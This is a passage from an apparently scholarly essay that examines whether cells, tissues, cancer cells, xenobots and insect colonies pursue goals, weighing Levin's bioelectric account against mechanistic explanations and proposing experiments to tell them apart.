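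But a whole can still be an agent when its parts conflict. Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, measures how much more of an agent a system is than its parts by how well it resolves the "frustrations" between them. This can mean accepting a short-term loss. For example, when two carts meet on a narrow bridge, both can cross only if one backs up first. On Watson's approach, such conflicts are the problems that a collective agent solves, so a group without any would have little to solve.

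People also remain agents when their desires conflict, as when a smoker wants to quit, so a collective shouldn't need complete unity to count as an agent. A more reasonable test is whether conflicts among its members get settled in a way that lets the group keep pursuing a goal.

### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Levin and Resnik's view that detecting agency depends on the observer invites a different objection. They say that a goal exists whenever goal-based tools give good prediction and control, and that the tools' success depends partly on the observer's skill. A tissue might then have goals for an expert experimenter but not for a clumsy one. If two biologists preferred different descriptions, nothing in the tissue would make either of them right, and no experiment could show that someone had attributed too much agency.

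The reply is that although people choose what to ask about a system, they can test rival descriptions of it by observing how it behaves. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner crosses the room every evening and stops at its charging dock. One person says it follows a stored route, and another says it homes in on the dock. Both descriptions fit what the robot has done so far. If someone moves the dock to the opposite wall and the robot turns towards it, the stored-route description is wrong.

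An experiment like this can rule out false claims about goals, but it can't show whether to prefer a correct description of the goal or a complete description of the circuits, because both predict the turn. Levin would choose the one that takes less effort to use, but that depends on the observer. A being with enormous computing power might predict people from their molecules, without needing to refer to beliefs or desires. If a system had goals only when the easiest description to use was one that referred to goals, people would have no goals relative to that being.

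Dennett replied to this kind of case that the being would miss a real pattern. The robot would reach the dock from almost anywhere in the room, by many different routes, and this is true whether or not anyone finds it useful. This seems to be Levin's best defence, but it makes goals more objective than he and Resnik say they are.

Usefulness also isn't enough to show that a system has a goal. Bourrat and Barron consider the liver a poor candidate for having goals, but they point out that physiologists can usefully say it is "for" cleansing the blood. This is shorthand, and the danger is that people will come to take it literally. Levin and Dennett had accused biologists of "teleophobia", an irrational fear of talking about purposes. Bourrat and Barron reply that "teleophilia", or attributing goals indiscriminately, is at least as counterproductive.

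Some goals may still be more than metaphors. In a review for the John Templeton Foundation (2023), Ball noted that atoms and molecules have no emotions, but nobody concludes from this that an animal's emotions are mere appearances. By the same reasoning, a tissue could have a goal even though its molecules don't. To show that a tissue has one, an experimenter would have to find something in it that acts as a set point, change that set point, and see whether the tissue builds something different.

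## Do cells and tissues pursue goals?

A salamander's leg might regrow because each cell follows fixed rules about its neighbours, or because the tissue corrects its distance from a finished leg. *Darwin's agential materials* (Levin, 2023) calls the first open-loop growth and the second closed-loop growth. Its example of an open loop is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. A few simple rules produce shapes called gliders that move across the grid. The rules include no comparison between a glider and a target shape, so if someone deletes one of its squares, they carry on from the damaged shape. Cells in a closed loop would follow local rules too, as the parts of a thermostat do, so the two kinds of growth differ in whether the rules include a comparison with some larger outcome.

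### Persistence, plasticity and the ball in the bowl

Both sides can accept a test that doesn't mention minds. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) uses persistence and plasticity, two marks of goal-directed behaviour that philosophers proposed in the twentieth century. A sea turtle returning to the beach where it hatched shows persistence when it corrects its course after a current carries it sideways, and plasticity in that it can set out from many parts of the ocean.

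Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned these marks into numbers. Their formula for persistence is

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*)/(1 − *R*),

where *N* is the number of moves, *G* is the number that go towards the goal, and *R* is the proportion that would do so by chance. They applied it to *E. coli* bacteria in a channel with an attractive chemical at one end. Chance alone would send half the moves the right way. In most of the channel the bacteria's persistence was about 0.04, which means that only about 52 moves in every 100 went towards the chemical.

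To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea plotted the length of each path against its starting distance from the goal and divided 1 by the slope. If each extra millimetre of distance adds a millimetre to the path, the score is 1. The bacteria scored 0.71 for one finishing line and 0.50 for another. A person who used one finger to search a metal plate for a hidden heat source scored 0.18, though the person's persistence was mostly much higher than the bacteria's. Lee and McShea warn against ranking the person and the bacteria, because the tasks were so different.

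A ball in a bowl is a hard case for this approach because it rolls back to the bottom after a push and gets there from anywhere on the side. In a bowl of syrup, the ball would creep straight down without overshooting and score a perfect 1 on both measures, well above the bacteria and the person. Lee and McShea are right not to offer their numbers as a way of deciding what has a goal.

Philosophers have tried several ways to exclude the ball from the things that count as goal-directed. Ernest Nagel required a system to have parts that respond to one another, which a solid ball lacks. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen requires a system to be far from equilibrium, as an animal is while it has food. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) points out that this requirement also excludes the creatures of Lenia, which are moving patterns in a computer world. They meet many of the usual criteria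 but have no obvious equivalent of energy. Babcock and McShea accept the ball as minimally goal-directed. In their theory, guidance always comes from a larger structure around the thing that moves, such as the Earth's magnetic field for the turtle or the bowl for the ball.

Putting an obstacle in the ball's way is a more informative test. A ball that meets a ridge of clay halfway down stays behind it. McMillen and Levin (2024), in *Collective intelligence*, make the same point with a bar magnet, which moves towards another magnet but stops at a barrier, while an intelligent system looks for a way round. William James described this ability as reaching a fixed end by variable means. It is a stricter requirement than Babcock and McShea's plasticity, which concerns only where a system starts. A tissue would show this ability, which a ball lacks, if it still reached its usual form after an experimenter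 blocked the usual route.

### What single cells do

Jennings observed that *Stentor* has a series of responses, from bending aside to swimming away, which made it an early example of varied means. His observations fell into disrepute after a 1967 attempt to repeat them failed, but that attempt had used a different species. In 2019 Joseph Dexter and colleagues at Harvard Medical School repeated the experiment with the right species, *Stentor roeselii*, using plastic beads instead of dye. Williams's *Single-Celled Organism Appears to Make Decisions* reports that they confirmed that a single cell has several responses and uses them in a definite order, though individual cells often skipped a step. Once a cell had contracted, whether it contracted again or let go appeared random, with even odds.

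The cell may be trying one remedy after another until the irritation stops, or the beads may be causing some chemical to build up inside it, with each response starting at a higher level of the chemical. In the second case, *Stentor* would run through its responses whether or not they helped. Psychologists have an experimental design that could distinguish these explanations. Two cells would receive identical bursts of beads, which would stop whenever the first cell bent aside, regardless of what the second cell did. If the first cell kept bending and the second moved on to contracting, the cells would be responding to whether their actions worked.

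This dispute is as old as the observations. According to *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, Jennings's contemporary Jacques Loeb explained the movements of such creatures as tropisms, which are reactions to light, chemicals or gravity acting unevenly on the body. Jennings also wanted a mechanism, but he expected it to be a simpler form of those in animals.

There is better evidence that single cells have memory. *Stentor coeruleus*, a related species, contracts within milliseconds when jolted, then takes about a minute to stretch out again. After many identical jolts it stops contracting, an example of habituation, the simplest kind of learning. For *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, Rajan, Makushok and colleagues built a device that delivered the jolts automatically and recorded every cell's response. The proportion of cells that contracted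 fell smoothly, but individual cells changed abruptly. Of 22 cells, 20 showed a significant change at a single point, and none showed a second.

These results fit a model in which each cell is either responsive or unresponsive. If each jolt gave a responsive cell a 10% chance of becoming unresponsive, about 35% of the cells would still be responsive after ten jolts. The group would seem to learn gradually, even though each cell switched abruptly. With gentler jolts, a model in which each cell changes gradually fit the data almost as well. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because a habituated cell still contracts if the jolt is stronger.

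Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026) found that forming the memory involves calcium signals and the attachment of phosphate groups to the cell's touch receptors, and that the memory can survive cell division. Rajan and Marshall (2024), in *Cellular cognition*, discuss models in which fairly simple chemical networks reproduce many features of animal habituation. The website Refractor reports an experiment in which *Stentor* also showed associative learning, which links one event with another. Samuel Gershman, a co-author of the study, was surprised because earlier evidence for associative learning in single cells was controversial.

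Habituation in *Stentor* is well established, and several laboratories have studied it since the 1960s. It is a form of memory, which doesn't by itself show that the cell has a goal. To attribute a goal to the cell, we would have to suppose that it is balancing safety against food, since it can't feed while contracted. We could test this by giving hungry and well-fed cells the same jolts. The hungry cells should stop contracting sooner if they are making this trade-off, but hunger should make no difference if only the history of jolts affects the receptors.

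The slime mould *Physarum*, a single cell with many nuclei that can spread over several centimetres, gives clearer evidence of a goal. In 2010 Audrey Dussutour and colleagues found that it grows best on food with about twice as much protein as carbohydrate. When they placed it between two patches that each had the wrong ratio, it spread over both in proportions that gave it roughly the right diet. For example, a mould between pure protein and an equal mixture of protein and carbohydrate would need to take a third of its food from the first patch and two-thirds from the second. With different patches, it would have to divide itself differently to get the same diet.

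A local explanation is still possible. The mould's tubes pulse, and if the food beneath each part affected how that part pulsed, the flow of material between the parts might settle at the right balance. One could test this by feeding a mould only protein for a day and then offering it the same two patches. If the mould regulates its whole diet, it should now take extra carbohydrate to compensate, whereas the earlier meal should not matter if each part responds only to the food it is touching.

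*Physarum* also habituates. *Thoughts from the forest floor* describes moulds that had to cross a bridge containing bitter quinine to reach food. Over five days they became less reluctant to cross, but they still avoided caffeine, so they hadn't just lost their sense of taste. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* adds that a mould can pass on such a response by fusing with another, and that the mechanisms remain unclear. Moulds that get used to salt store it in their bodies, so fusion may transfer the chemical itself.

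Even human kidney cells can show a well-known feature of memory. Students remember more if they spread their revision over several sessions, and in 2024 Nikolay Kukushkin and colleagues at New York University looked for the same effect in two lines of human cells that were not nerve cells. They gave the cells a gene that produces a glowing protein when a pathway involved in memory is active, then activated the pathway with a chemical, applied in either four short, spaced pulses or one long pulse. The spaced pulses made the cells glow more strongly and for longer. Blocking either of two proteins in the pathway, ERK or CREB, removed the difference.

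In a separate Tufts study, *Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells* (2020), Bonzanni, Rouleau and colleagues repeatedly shone light on human kidney cells that carried a light-sensitive protein. The cells' electrical response shrank with each flash and recovered when the flashes stopped. Simple mechanisms may be enough to explain both habituation and the advantage of spaced training, since *Engineering Basal Cognition* describes minimal genetic circuits for each. Neither experiment gave the cells anything to achieve. A more relevant one would expose cells to spaced doses of a mild poison, then test whether they survived a later dose better and whether they found another way to survive if the experimenters blocked their usual defence.

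### What tissues do

Some of the best evidence that tissues use varied means to reach the same end long predates Levin's work. In the 1940s Gerhard Fankhauser at Princeton raised newts with extra sets of chromosomes, which made their cells larger. The newts were still about the normal size because they had fewer cells. In a normal newt, several cells form a ring around each of the fine tubes in the kidney. Fewer of the larger cells made up the ring, and when the cells were extremely large, a single cell bent around to form the tube by itself. The tube stayed about the same width. Mouse embryos with doubled chromosomes also compensate for larger cells by having fewer of them.

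Levin often uses this example because joining cells side by side and bending one cell into a ring are different ways to build a tube. But physics might fix the width without any comparison to a target. The fluid inside a tube pushes outwards, the stretched wall resists, and the width at which they balance need not depend on the number of cells in the wall. A balloon made from four patches of rubber can inflate to the same size as one made from eight. An experimenter could test this by raising the pressure slightly and keeping it there. A tube whose width depended only on this balance would stay wider, while one with a set point for width should thicken its wall or pull its cells inwards until it returned to its normal width.

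In 2012 Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin disrupted the development of frog embryos so that the tadpoles had misshapen faces, and measured the positions of their organs over the following months. The jaws and gill arches became more normal in shape and position, moving along paths that they do not take in normal development. McMillen and Levin describe such animals as becoming normal frogs. Kelly McLaughlin's laboratory, also at Tufts, reported in 2019 that tadpoles could correct facial defects with several different causes. The correction began before metamorphosis and did not depend on thyroid hormone, which drives metamorphosis, so it wasn't just a by-product of the rebuilding that turns any tadpole into a frog.

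The tadpoles do well on persistence and on starting points, but it is less clear what they correct towards. Vandenberg and colleagues themselves suggested that each organ adjusts its position relative to the organs around it, which could work without any representation of a face. A surgeon could test this by moving a jaw and its neighbours together, keeping the distances between them normal but putting the whole group in the wrong place. If each organ responds only to its neighbours, the group should stay there. If the group moved back as a unit, that would be much stronger evidence of a target for the whole face.

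An older experiment that McMillen and Levin cite raises a similar question. Surgeons grafted an amphibian's tail onto its flank, where it slowly turned into a limb, and the cells at its tip became toes. McMillen and Levin argue that nothing was wrong in the tip's immediate surroundings, so the error existed only at the level of the whole body. That is true at the start, but signals from the flank could have changed the base of the tail, and each region could then have changed the next. If the transformation always begins at the base and a barrier halfway along stops it, signals passed from neighbour to neighbour would be enough to explain the toes.

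Experiments on flatworms come closest to finding a set point and changing it. If a planarian loses its head and tail, the middle piece normally grows a new head at the front and a new tail at the back. In 2017 Fallon Durant and colleagues in Levin's laboratory kept such pieces for three days in octanol, a chemical that closes the channels between neighbouring cells. About a quarter of the pieces grew a head at each end, and nearly all the others grew into normal-looking worms. When the researchers cut the normal-looking worms again, in plain water, about a quarter of the new pieces grew two heads. The two-headed worms also kept regrowing two heads after later cuts, although their genes had not changed.

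A two-headed worm may regrow two heads because the tissue at both ends still carries the chemical marks of a head. The normal-looking worms, which regrew two heads about a quarter of the time, are harder to explain. Durant and colleagues found no difference from ordinary worms in their stem cells or in the activity of the main genes that distinguish head from tail. The pattern of voltages across their bodies did differ, and drugs that changed the voltages could make later regrowth normal again. The voltage pattern looks very much like a dial in this respect, but a switch balanced between two positions would better explain the mixed results, because a dial set to two heads should produce two heads every time. Levin's group later modelled the worms as a circuit with two stable states.

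Cutting a notch in the side of a two-headed worm could test whether the worm has a target shape with two heads. If it does, it should fill in the notch and stop. If the treatment instead left the tissue prone to make a head at any wound, the worm might grow a third. Other laboratories have made two-headed planarians by silencing the gene for β-catenin, a protein that helps to distinguish tail from head. But the hidden change in normal-looking worms was found by Levin's laboratory, so independent replication would be valuable.

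Bourrat and Barron would also ask whose goal this is, because they warn against crediting a part with a goal that belongs to the whole. Most tissues fail their relocation test, though they mention planarian grafts as a partial exception. A flatworm fragment is harder for their view to explain than a graft, because it survives alone in water and becomes a complete animal. It seems odd to deny the fragment a goal but grant one to the worm it becomes two weeks later.

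### The 2023 simulation

Cells that keep themselves alive somehow evolved to form tissues that keep their shape. Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues (2023), in *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis*, simulated one way this might have happened. They used the French flag problem, a standard puzzle in developmental biology, in which a sheet of identical cells must form a blue, a white and a red stripe. A cell was red if it held less than 5 units of a signalling chemical, white if it held 5 to 10, and blue if it held more than 10. All the cells began blue. Each contained a copy of the same small neural network, which controlled how much of the chemical the cell passed on and how far it opened the channels to its neighbours.

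Each cell started with 70 units of energy, used 0.8 at each step, and died if it ran out. It received more energy the closer its stripe was to the correct pattern, so its survival depended partly on cells far away. The researchers ran 250 generations and selected only for the percentage of cells with the right colour over 100 steps of development. The tissue they studied most closely got about 94% of its cells right on average.

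The researchers had not selected for repair, but when they turned two columns of the red stripe white at step 110, the tissue restored the stripe within ten steps, although a few blue cells appeared in the white one. The tissue also lasted for 1,000 steps, ten times longer than any tissue had lived during evolution, with an average of 88% of the pattern correct. It was persistent after small disturbances, but it died after the researchers turned the whole red stripe white, and it seemed to do less well when the cells began in random states.

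The researchers had supplied part of the goal. One of the network's eleven inputs was the percentage difference between the size of a cell's group (the connected cells of the same colour) and the size of a finished stripe. In a tissue of 90 cells, a finished stripe has 30, so a cell in a group of 24 would receive an error of 20%. The cells therefore had a sensor and a set point for stripe size from the beginning, and they evolved a way to use them. A useful test would be to run the simulation again without that input. If the tissues still repaired themselves, they would have had to evolve their own error signal.

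The simulation also tested Levin's idea that goals grow when stress spreads between cells. The researchers gave the cells a second chemical, which they called stress, and let evolution determine whether and how they used it. Stress can link cells in the way Levin proposes, but only one of the ten successful tissues needed it. When the researchers held stress at zero in that tissue, it got 67% of the pattern right and the cells in the red stripe died. Three of the others did better without stress. When the researchers changed the target partway through development, the tissue that needed stress scored 89%, against an average of 73% for the other nine, but one tissue is weak evidence.

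The simulated tissues sometimes suddenly began to remodel themselves after a long quiet period, so Pio-Lopez and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in planarians. They cut pieces from in front of the tail and kept them for three days in a drug that blocks a signal needed for regrowth. The pieces became headless worms, a condition biologists had assumed was permanent. The researchers followed 181 of them until they died, and 22% began to change shape after at least four weeks, without any new injury. Of these roughly 40 worms, about 24 grew a normal head. Some of the rest split in two and grew a head at the back, and others produced outgrowths that never became heads.

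Perhaps the worms eventually detected that they had no head and corrected the error. Or the drug may have worn off at different times in different worms, allowing ordinary regrowth to begin. The other 78% never changed, but headless worms can't eat, so they may have died before they could regrow a head. Measuring the blocked signal each week would help test these explanations. If the signal returned to normal long before the head began to grow, a lingering effect of the drug on it could not explain the delay. The match with the simulation is loose in any case, because the simulated tissues had lost no part and later restored a pattern they had already built.

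Levin has described a more general way to look for error correction. In Thoughtforms Life's *Discussion with Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock 1*, he says that anti-anxiety drugs can "cut the loop" in embryos and regenerating organs, so that cells still measure the error but put less effort into reducing it. If such a drug also impaired normal development, the result would show only that growing tissue needs the chemistry the drug disrupts. But if embryos on the drug developed normally when left alone and could no longer correct a misplaced jaw, it would be hard to argue that the same fixed rules produce both normal development and the correction.

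## How cells become one larger agent, and how cancer undoes it

If a tissue corrects errors that no single cell could detect, something must make its cells work together. Levin's main candidate is the gap junction, a channel that joins the interiors of two neighbouring cells and lets ions and small molecules pass between them. In *Bioelectric networks*, Levin (2023) calls the electrical networks that cells form through these channels "cognitive glue". He thinks these networks coordinated cells long before animals had brains.

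### What passes through a gap junction

Most signals reach a cell from outside, when a molecule released by another cell attaches to a receptor on its surface. The receiving cell can respond to the signal or ignore it. A gap junction bypasses the receptors. In the 2022 paper, Levin describes an injury that makes the calcium level in one cell jump. Some of the calcium flows through the junction into the next cell and sets off the same reactions there. Nothing about a calcium ion shows which cell it came from, so the second cell now carries the trace of an injury it never had. Levin calls this a false memory for that cell but a true one for the pair.

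If cells keep mixing their contents like this, they can't keep separate histories, and they come to share both memories and harm. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle of game theory, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Levin argues that coupled cells can't betray each other because whatever one does to its neighbour immediately affects it too. His group has been analysing versions of the game in which players can also merge or split.

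Coupling could also enlarge each part of a feedback loop. Cells deep in a tissue receive information from its edge, so the group measures a wider area than any one cell could. Many cells can grow or move at once, so the group also acts on a larger scale. The set point could be a voltage pattern across the whole group. Gap junctions, like ion channels, open and close with voltage, so coupled cells can settle into one of several stable patterns. Levin thinks such patterns store target shapes, including the altered target in flatworms that regrow two heads.

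In the best illustration, Levin's laboratory gave some cells in frog embryos an extra ion channel. This brought the cells to the voltage typical of a future eye, and they built an eye even in the gut. When only a few cells had the channel, they recruited neighbours that lacked it, and together they made a lens of normal size. This is good evidence that the cells were building something larger than any of them. But it doesn't show that they recruited their neighbours through gap junctions, since embryologists have known for a century that one tissue can direct another's development, often by secreting chemicals.

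### Two coupled cells

A calculation with two cells shows how much coupling achieves by itself. Each cell's own channels pull it towards a resting voltage, *E*, with conductance *g*. Current flows between the cells with conductance *G*. The voltages stop changing when the net current into each cell is zero:

*g*(*E*<sub>1</sub> − *V*<sub>1</sub>) + *G*(*V*<sub>2</sub> − *V*<sub>1</sub>) = 0  and  *g*(*E*<sub>2</sub> − *V*<sub>2</sub>) + *G*(*V*<sub>1</sub> − *V*<sub>2</sub>) = 0.

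Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the steady difference:

*V*<sub>2</sub> − *V*<sub>1</sub> = *g*(*E*<sub>2</sub> − *E*<sub>1</sub>)/(*g* + 2*G*).

If the resting values are −70 and −30 millivolts (mV) and *g* = 1, the voltages differ by 40 mV without coupling (*G* = 0). With *G* = 2 they differ by only 8 mV, and the cells sit at −54 and −46 mV. Each cell's voltage now depends on both cells' channels. *The interplay between genetic and bioelectrical signaling permits a spatial regionalisation* likewise treats the voltage map of a whole tissue as a characteristic of the ensemble of cells.

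However, coupling evens out the cells' voltages without, by itself, giving them a shared goal. The average voltage is −50 mV whether the cells are coupled or not. If the second cell's channels fail and its resting value rises to −10 mV, the average rises to −40 mV and nothing brings it back. The wired thermostats, by contrast, measured the average temperature and made up for a broken heater. These two cells are more like two heated rooms with the door open between them, where the temperatures converge but each heater is still controlled by its own thermostat setting.

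The same equations suggest that Levin overstates the case against betrayal, because coupling reduces what a cell gains from betrayal but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the first cell harms the second by raising its resting value by 10 mV. With *G* = 2, the second cell's voltage rises by 6 mV and the first cell's by 4. The first cell therefore bears less of the harm than the second, and would still come out ahead if it gained enough from the act. Only very strong coupling would make the two shares nearly equal, and a cell can weaken the coupling by closing its gap junctions.

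Simple local rules can produce large-scale patterns. Chernet, Fields and Levin (2015), in *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos*, modelled an early frog embryo as a grid of 100 cells. At each step, a cell compared the total polarisation of its four neighbours with their total depolarisation, and shifted its own values by 20% in the direction of whichever was greater. The starting values were random, apart from a 27% bias between left and right. The cells nearly always settled into two large blocks, one polarised and one depolarised, despite the noise in individual cells. But no part of the model compared the blocks with a target. With the opposite starting bias, the same rule would have produced the mirror image just as reliably.

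### Sharing stress

Levin proposes that stress spreads between cells, which might explain how a group of cells that share a signal comes to work on a shared task. Shreesha and Levin (2024), in *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences*, tested this in a model where a scrambled grid of black and white cells had to form a smiling face. A cell was stressed if its colour was wrong for its position. Stressed cells could swap places with one another, but cells that were already correct blocked their way. In one version, a stressed cell could pass its stress to a cell blocking it, and the blocking cell then opened a temporary passage.

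Shreesha and Levin let populations of these grids evolve for 1,000 generations. On a grid of 30 by 30 cells, populations that shared stress completed the face by about generation 400. Populations whose cells could move but not share stress ended with a fitness of only 0.91, where 1 is a perfect face. They did worse than populations whose cells couldn't move and improved only by mutation, which reached 0.975. At the start of development, sharing stress also let a moving cell affect another cell 30 squares away, compared with 5 squares without sharing. On a grid of 50 by 50, no population finished the face.

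The simulation shows that cells need not be altruistic to cooperate, because each acts only to reduce its own stress. It does not show how the group acquires a larger goal, because every cell received a signal about whether it was in the right place, so the face was the target from the start. Sharing stress in this program only lets a moving cell through, and a rule that let every moving cell through without any signal would presumably work as well. A neighbour that lets a cell through also stays in its correct place in the simulation, whereas a real cell that moves aside may not get its place back.

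In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022) describe a more demanding kind of sharing, in which an agent turns the sensors that monitor its own state outwards and makes relieving others' stress one of its goals. They argue that this expands what the agent can care about. A cell that receives leaked stress has not adopted that goal, since it could relieve its own stress just as well by closing the channel.

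### Cancer as a shrinking self

Levin thinks that the channels close in cancer. In his 2019 account, a cell that loses its electrical connections treats the rest of the body as its environment, so its self shrinks to the size of one cell. Its self also shrinks in time. A normal cell helps to maintain an organ for decades, while a cancer cell multiplies in a way that may kill the body, and itself, within a year. Levin says that cancer cells are no more selfish than other cells, because both work for a self and only the size of that self differs. The shrinkage can be partial, as in teratomas, which are tumours that contain teeth, hair and muscle but never form a working body.

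In the standard account, cancer starts with DNA mutations that switch on genes that drive cell division or disable genes that restrain it. A cell with such a mutation leaves more descendants than its neighbours. Further mutations accumulate, and selection favours whichever lineage grows and survives best. This explains why tobacco smoke and radiation cause cancer, why mutations in the same few genes turn up in many tumours, and why tumours become resistant to drugs. Selection among cells depends on how well they grow and survive now, so a fast-growing lineage will spread even if it eventually kills the body. The standard account can therefore explain this short-sighted growth without supposing that a self has shrunk.

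Few biologists believe that mutations alone explain cancer, and many study how surrounding tissue restrains a tumour. Levin goes further and expects that reconnecting a cancer cell could make it normal again while its mutations remain. His laboratory has tested this in tadpoles. In *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, Chernet and Levin (2014) injected frog embryos with genetic instructions for cancer-causing proteins. Many tadpoles developed tumour-like growths, with extra cell division, little oxygen and high acidity.

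Chernet and Levin then gave cells elsewhere in the embryo a potassium channel that made their voltage more negative. This reduced the number of tadpoles with growths by 29% for one cancer-causing gene, *Gli1*, and by more than a third for another, *Xrel3*. Keeping embryos in chloride-rich water, which makes cells more negative in a different way, reduced growths from a mutant human gene, *KRAS*, by 37.5%. In another experiment, chloride alone reduced growths by 31.5%, and extra copies of a natural chloride channel in distant cells raised the reduction to 44.3%. A defective version of the channel eliminated the effect. The cancer-causing protein was often still abundant in tadpoles that had no growth.

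Two years later the laboratory controlled the voltage with light. In *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis*, Chernet, Adams and colleagues (2016) put light-sensitive proteins into the same cells as the mutant *KRAS*. Shining light on one protein led to 32% fewer tadpoles with growths, and shining it on another led to 31% fewer. When they switched on the light only after growths had formed, 31% more tadpoles returned to normal than among those with the same protein kept unlit. Three drugs designed to block cancer signals made no difference to the growths.

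These are relative reductions, so most of the growths that would have formed still did. The results also come from one laboratory and one kind of animal. Even so, a voltage change far from a growth could prevent it, and a later change could reverse it, which is hard to explain if the mutant protein alone is enough to make a tumour.

They are easier to explain without a shrinking self. Chernet and Levin traced the long-range effect to butyrate, a small molecule that bacteria in the tadpole probably supply. Voltage affects how much butyrate crosses a cell's membrane, and butyrate blocks an enzyme that helps to control which genes are active. *Xenopus Models of Cancer* summarises the suggested result as more butyrate entering the tumour and less cell division there. On this explanation, the voltage change works like a drug. Levin could reply that finding a mechanism doesn't rule out a goal.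 But then the rescued cells should take up their normal work in the body as well as stop dividing. In the light experiment, the activity of two muscle genes fell back to normal levels, which is some evidence that they do. Tracking the cells themselves into healthy muscle would be much better evidence.

Desoyer, Šupe and colleagues (2026), in *Cancer*, reviewed 26 studies and found that cancer cells consistently have less negative membrane voltages than healthy cells. In tadpoles, growths measured roughly −10 to −30 mV and healthy tissue −50 to −70 mV. But normal cells also become less negative as they enter the division cycle, and a less negative membrane can make K-Ras proteins cluster, which strengthens their growth signal. Voltage may therefore act on each cell separately. Desoyer and colleagues conclude that abnormal voltage is a consequence of cancer signalling and, in some contexts,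 a cause.

### When the channels stay open

The 2015 study tested the gap junctions directly, and its results fit poorly with Levin's account. Chernet and colleagues injected the cancer-causing gene along with two dyes, one small enough to pass through gap junctions and one too large. In all five tadpoles tested, the small dye spread from the growth into healthy tissue, so the growths were still connected to it through gap junctions.

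Blocking gap junctions made growths less common, although on this account it should have made them more common. Without any blocking, about 35% of tadpoles developed growths. That figure fell by 6.6 percentage points when the researchers blocked the junctions on the same side of the body as the gene, by 5.8 points when they blocked them on both sides, and by 15.8 points when they blocked them only on the opposite side. Adding permanently open gap junctions on the opposite side, or on both sides, raised it by 6.4 to 11.4 points.

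Chernet and colleagues explained this with a model in which the two sides of the embryo send each other electrical signals that slow cell division. If a blocked side can't receive the other's signals, it sends stronger ones, which restrain a growth across the midline. The model fits the data well, but they built it to explain results they already had and chose several assumptions for that purpose. It did make one successful new prediction, that the arrangement of the treatments would matter most along the left-right axis. If the model is right, a cell can be connected to the body without being under its control, because control depends on which signals pass and where.

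Evidence from other animals is mixed. Chernet and colleagues cite mice that lacked one gap-junction protein and developed liver tumours 25 times as often as usual, and note that most human tumours make less of these proteins. But some breast cancers and melanomas use gap junctions to spread, so loss of coupling can't be what defines cancer, though it probably contributes to many cancers.

Levin's best case for cancer without mutations concerns pigment cells. When his laboratory made certain other cells less electrically negative in tadpoles with normal genes, the pigment cells multiplied and invaded blood vessels, as in melanoma. This supports the claim that faulty signals can produce cancer-like behaviour. It fits less well with the idea that the cells withdraw into separate selves, because Levin also reports that either all the pigment cells in a tadpole changed or none did. Cells that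 had withdrawn should change one by one. Chernet and Levin say serotonin carries the signal. If it reached every pigment cell at a similar strength, the cells could all change together without being coupled.

### Is coupling necessary or sufficient?

The tadpole growths show that gap junctions are not enough to keep a cell working for the body. Adding more may not help either, since Levin himself warned in 2019 that too much sharing produces a "homogenous soup". In the two-cell example, raising *G* from 2 to 20 reduces the voltage difference from 8 mV to about 1 mV. Two cells with the same voltage can't store a pattern, so a tissue has to keep some of its cells different from others to remember a shape.

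Cells can also coordinate without gap junctions. The *Bacillus* colonies that Lyon describes send electrical signals by releasing ions into the space outside the cells. Pio-Lopez and colleagues cite another bacterial colony, in which a response to nitrogen shortage forms concentric rings that help determine where spores develop. In *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body*, Levin (2024) accepts that chemical and mechanical signals very likely do similar work in animals. His reason for concentrating on electricity is practical, since neuroscientists already have tools for reading and changing it. The general claim is then that cells need some way to share information selectively, which is plausible but much less specific than the claim about signals with no mark of origin.

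Xenobots offer a way to test what coupling adds, because their cells have left one body and formed another. Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Levin and Josh Bongard introduced them in 2020. Xenobots are clumps of genetically unmodified cells from embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis*, about a millimetre across or less. Later versions, made from cells that would normally have become skin, grow beating hairs called cilia and use them to swim. They can close a cut, and groups of them push loose cells into piles.

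Little of this requires a goal that belongs to the whole clump. A xenobot's path could result from its shape and the beating of its cilia, just as a boat with one stronger oar goes in circles. Piles can form wherever moving objects sweep up loose material. Closing a cut looks more like error correction, but sticky cells tend to pull together into a ball anyway. Stronger evidence would be a xenobot sculpted into a wedge that became a wedge again after a deep cut. Researchers could then block its gap junctions and cut it again. If it still recovered the wedge, the goal would not depend on gap junctions. If xenobots with working gap junctions only ever rounded up into balls, they would be coupled cells with no sign of a larger target shape.

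## Do insect colonies decide as single agents?

McMillen and Levin place insect colonies on the same spectrum as brains, and use the term "liquid brains" for collectives whose units move about, unlike most neurons. Honeybees' bodies aren't joined internally, so a colony would be only an aggregate, however well its members cooperated, if merging into one agent required a shared interior. Levin doesn't draw that conclusion. House-hunting is a good test of the comparison with brains because the whole colony has to end up in one place, and experimenters can choose which homes to offer.

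### How a swarm chooses a home

In spring, several thousand worker bees leave their hive with the queen and hang in a cluster nearby for a few days. Several hundred of the oldest, the scouts, look for a cavity to nest in. A scout that finds one returns and performs a waggle dance, which indicates where the cavity is. She dances longer for a better site, so more scouts inspect it, and those that approve dance for it too. Once the scouts at one site reach a certain number, called a quorum, they start making a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up for flight. No scout has to visit every site or count how many scouts support each one.

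*Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (Seeley, Visscher and colleagues, 2012) found that scouts also inhibit one another's dancing. A scout sends a stop signal by butting her head against a dancer and vibrating for about a fifth of a second. One signal has little effect, but several make the dancer more likely to stop. Of 40 dancers filmed closely, 23 received stop signals and stopped dancing an average of 36 seconds after the first signal.

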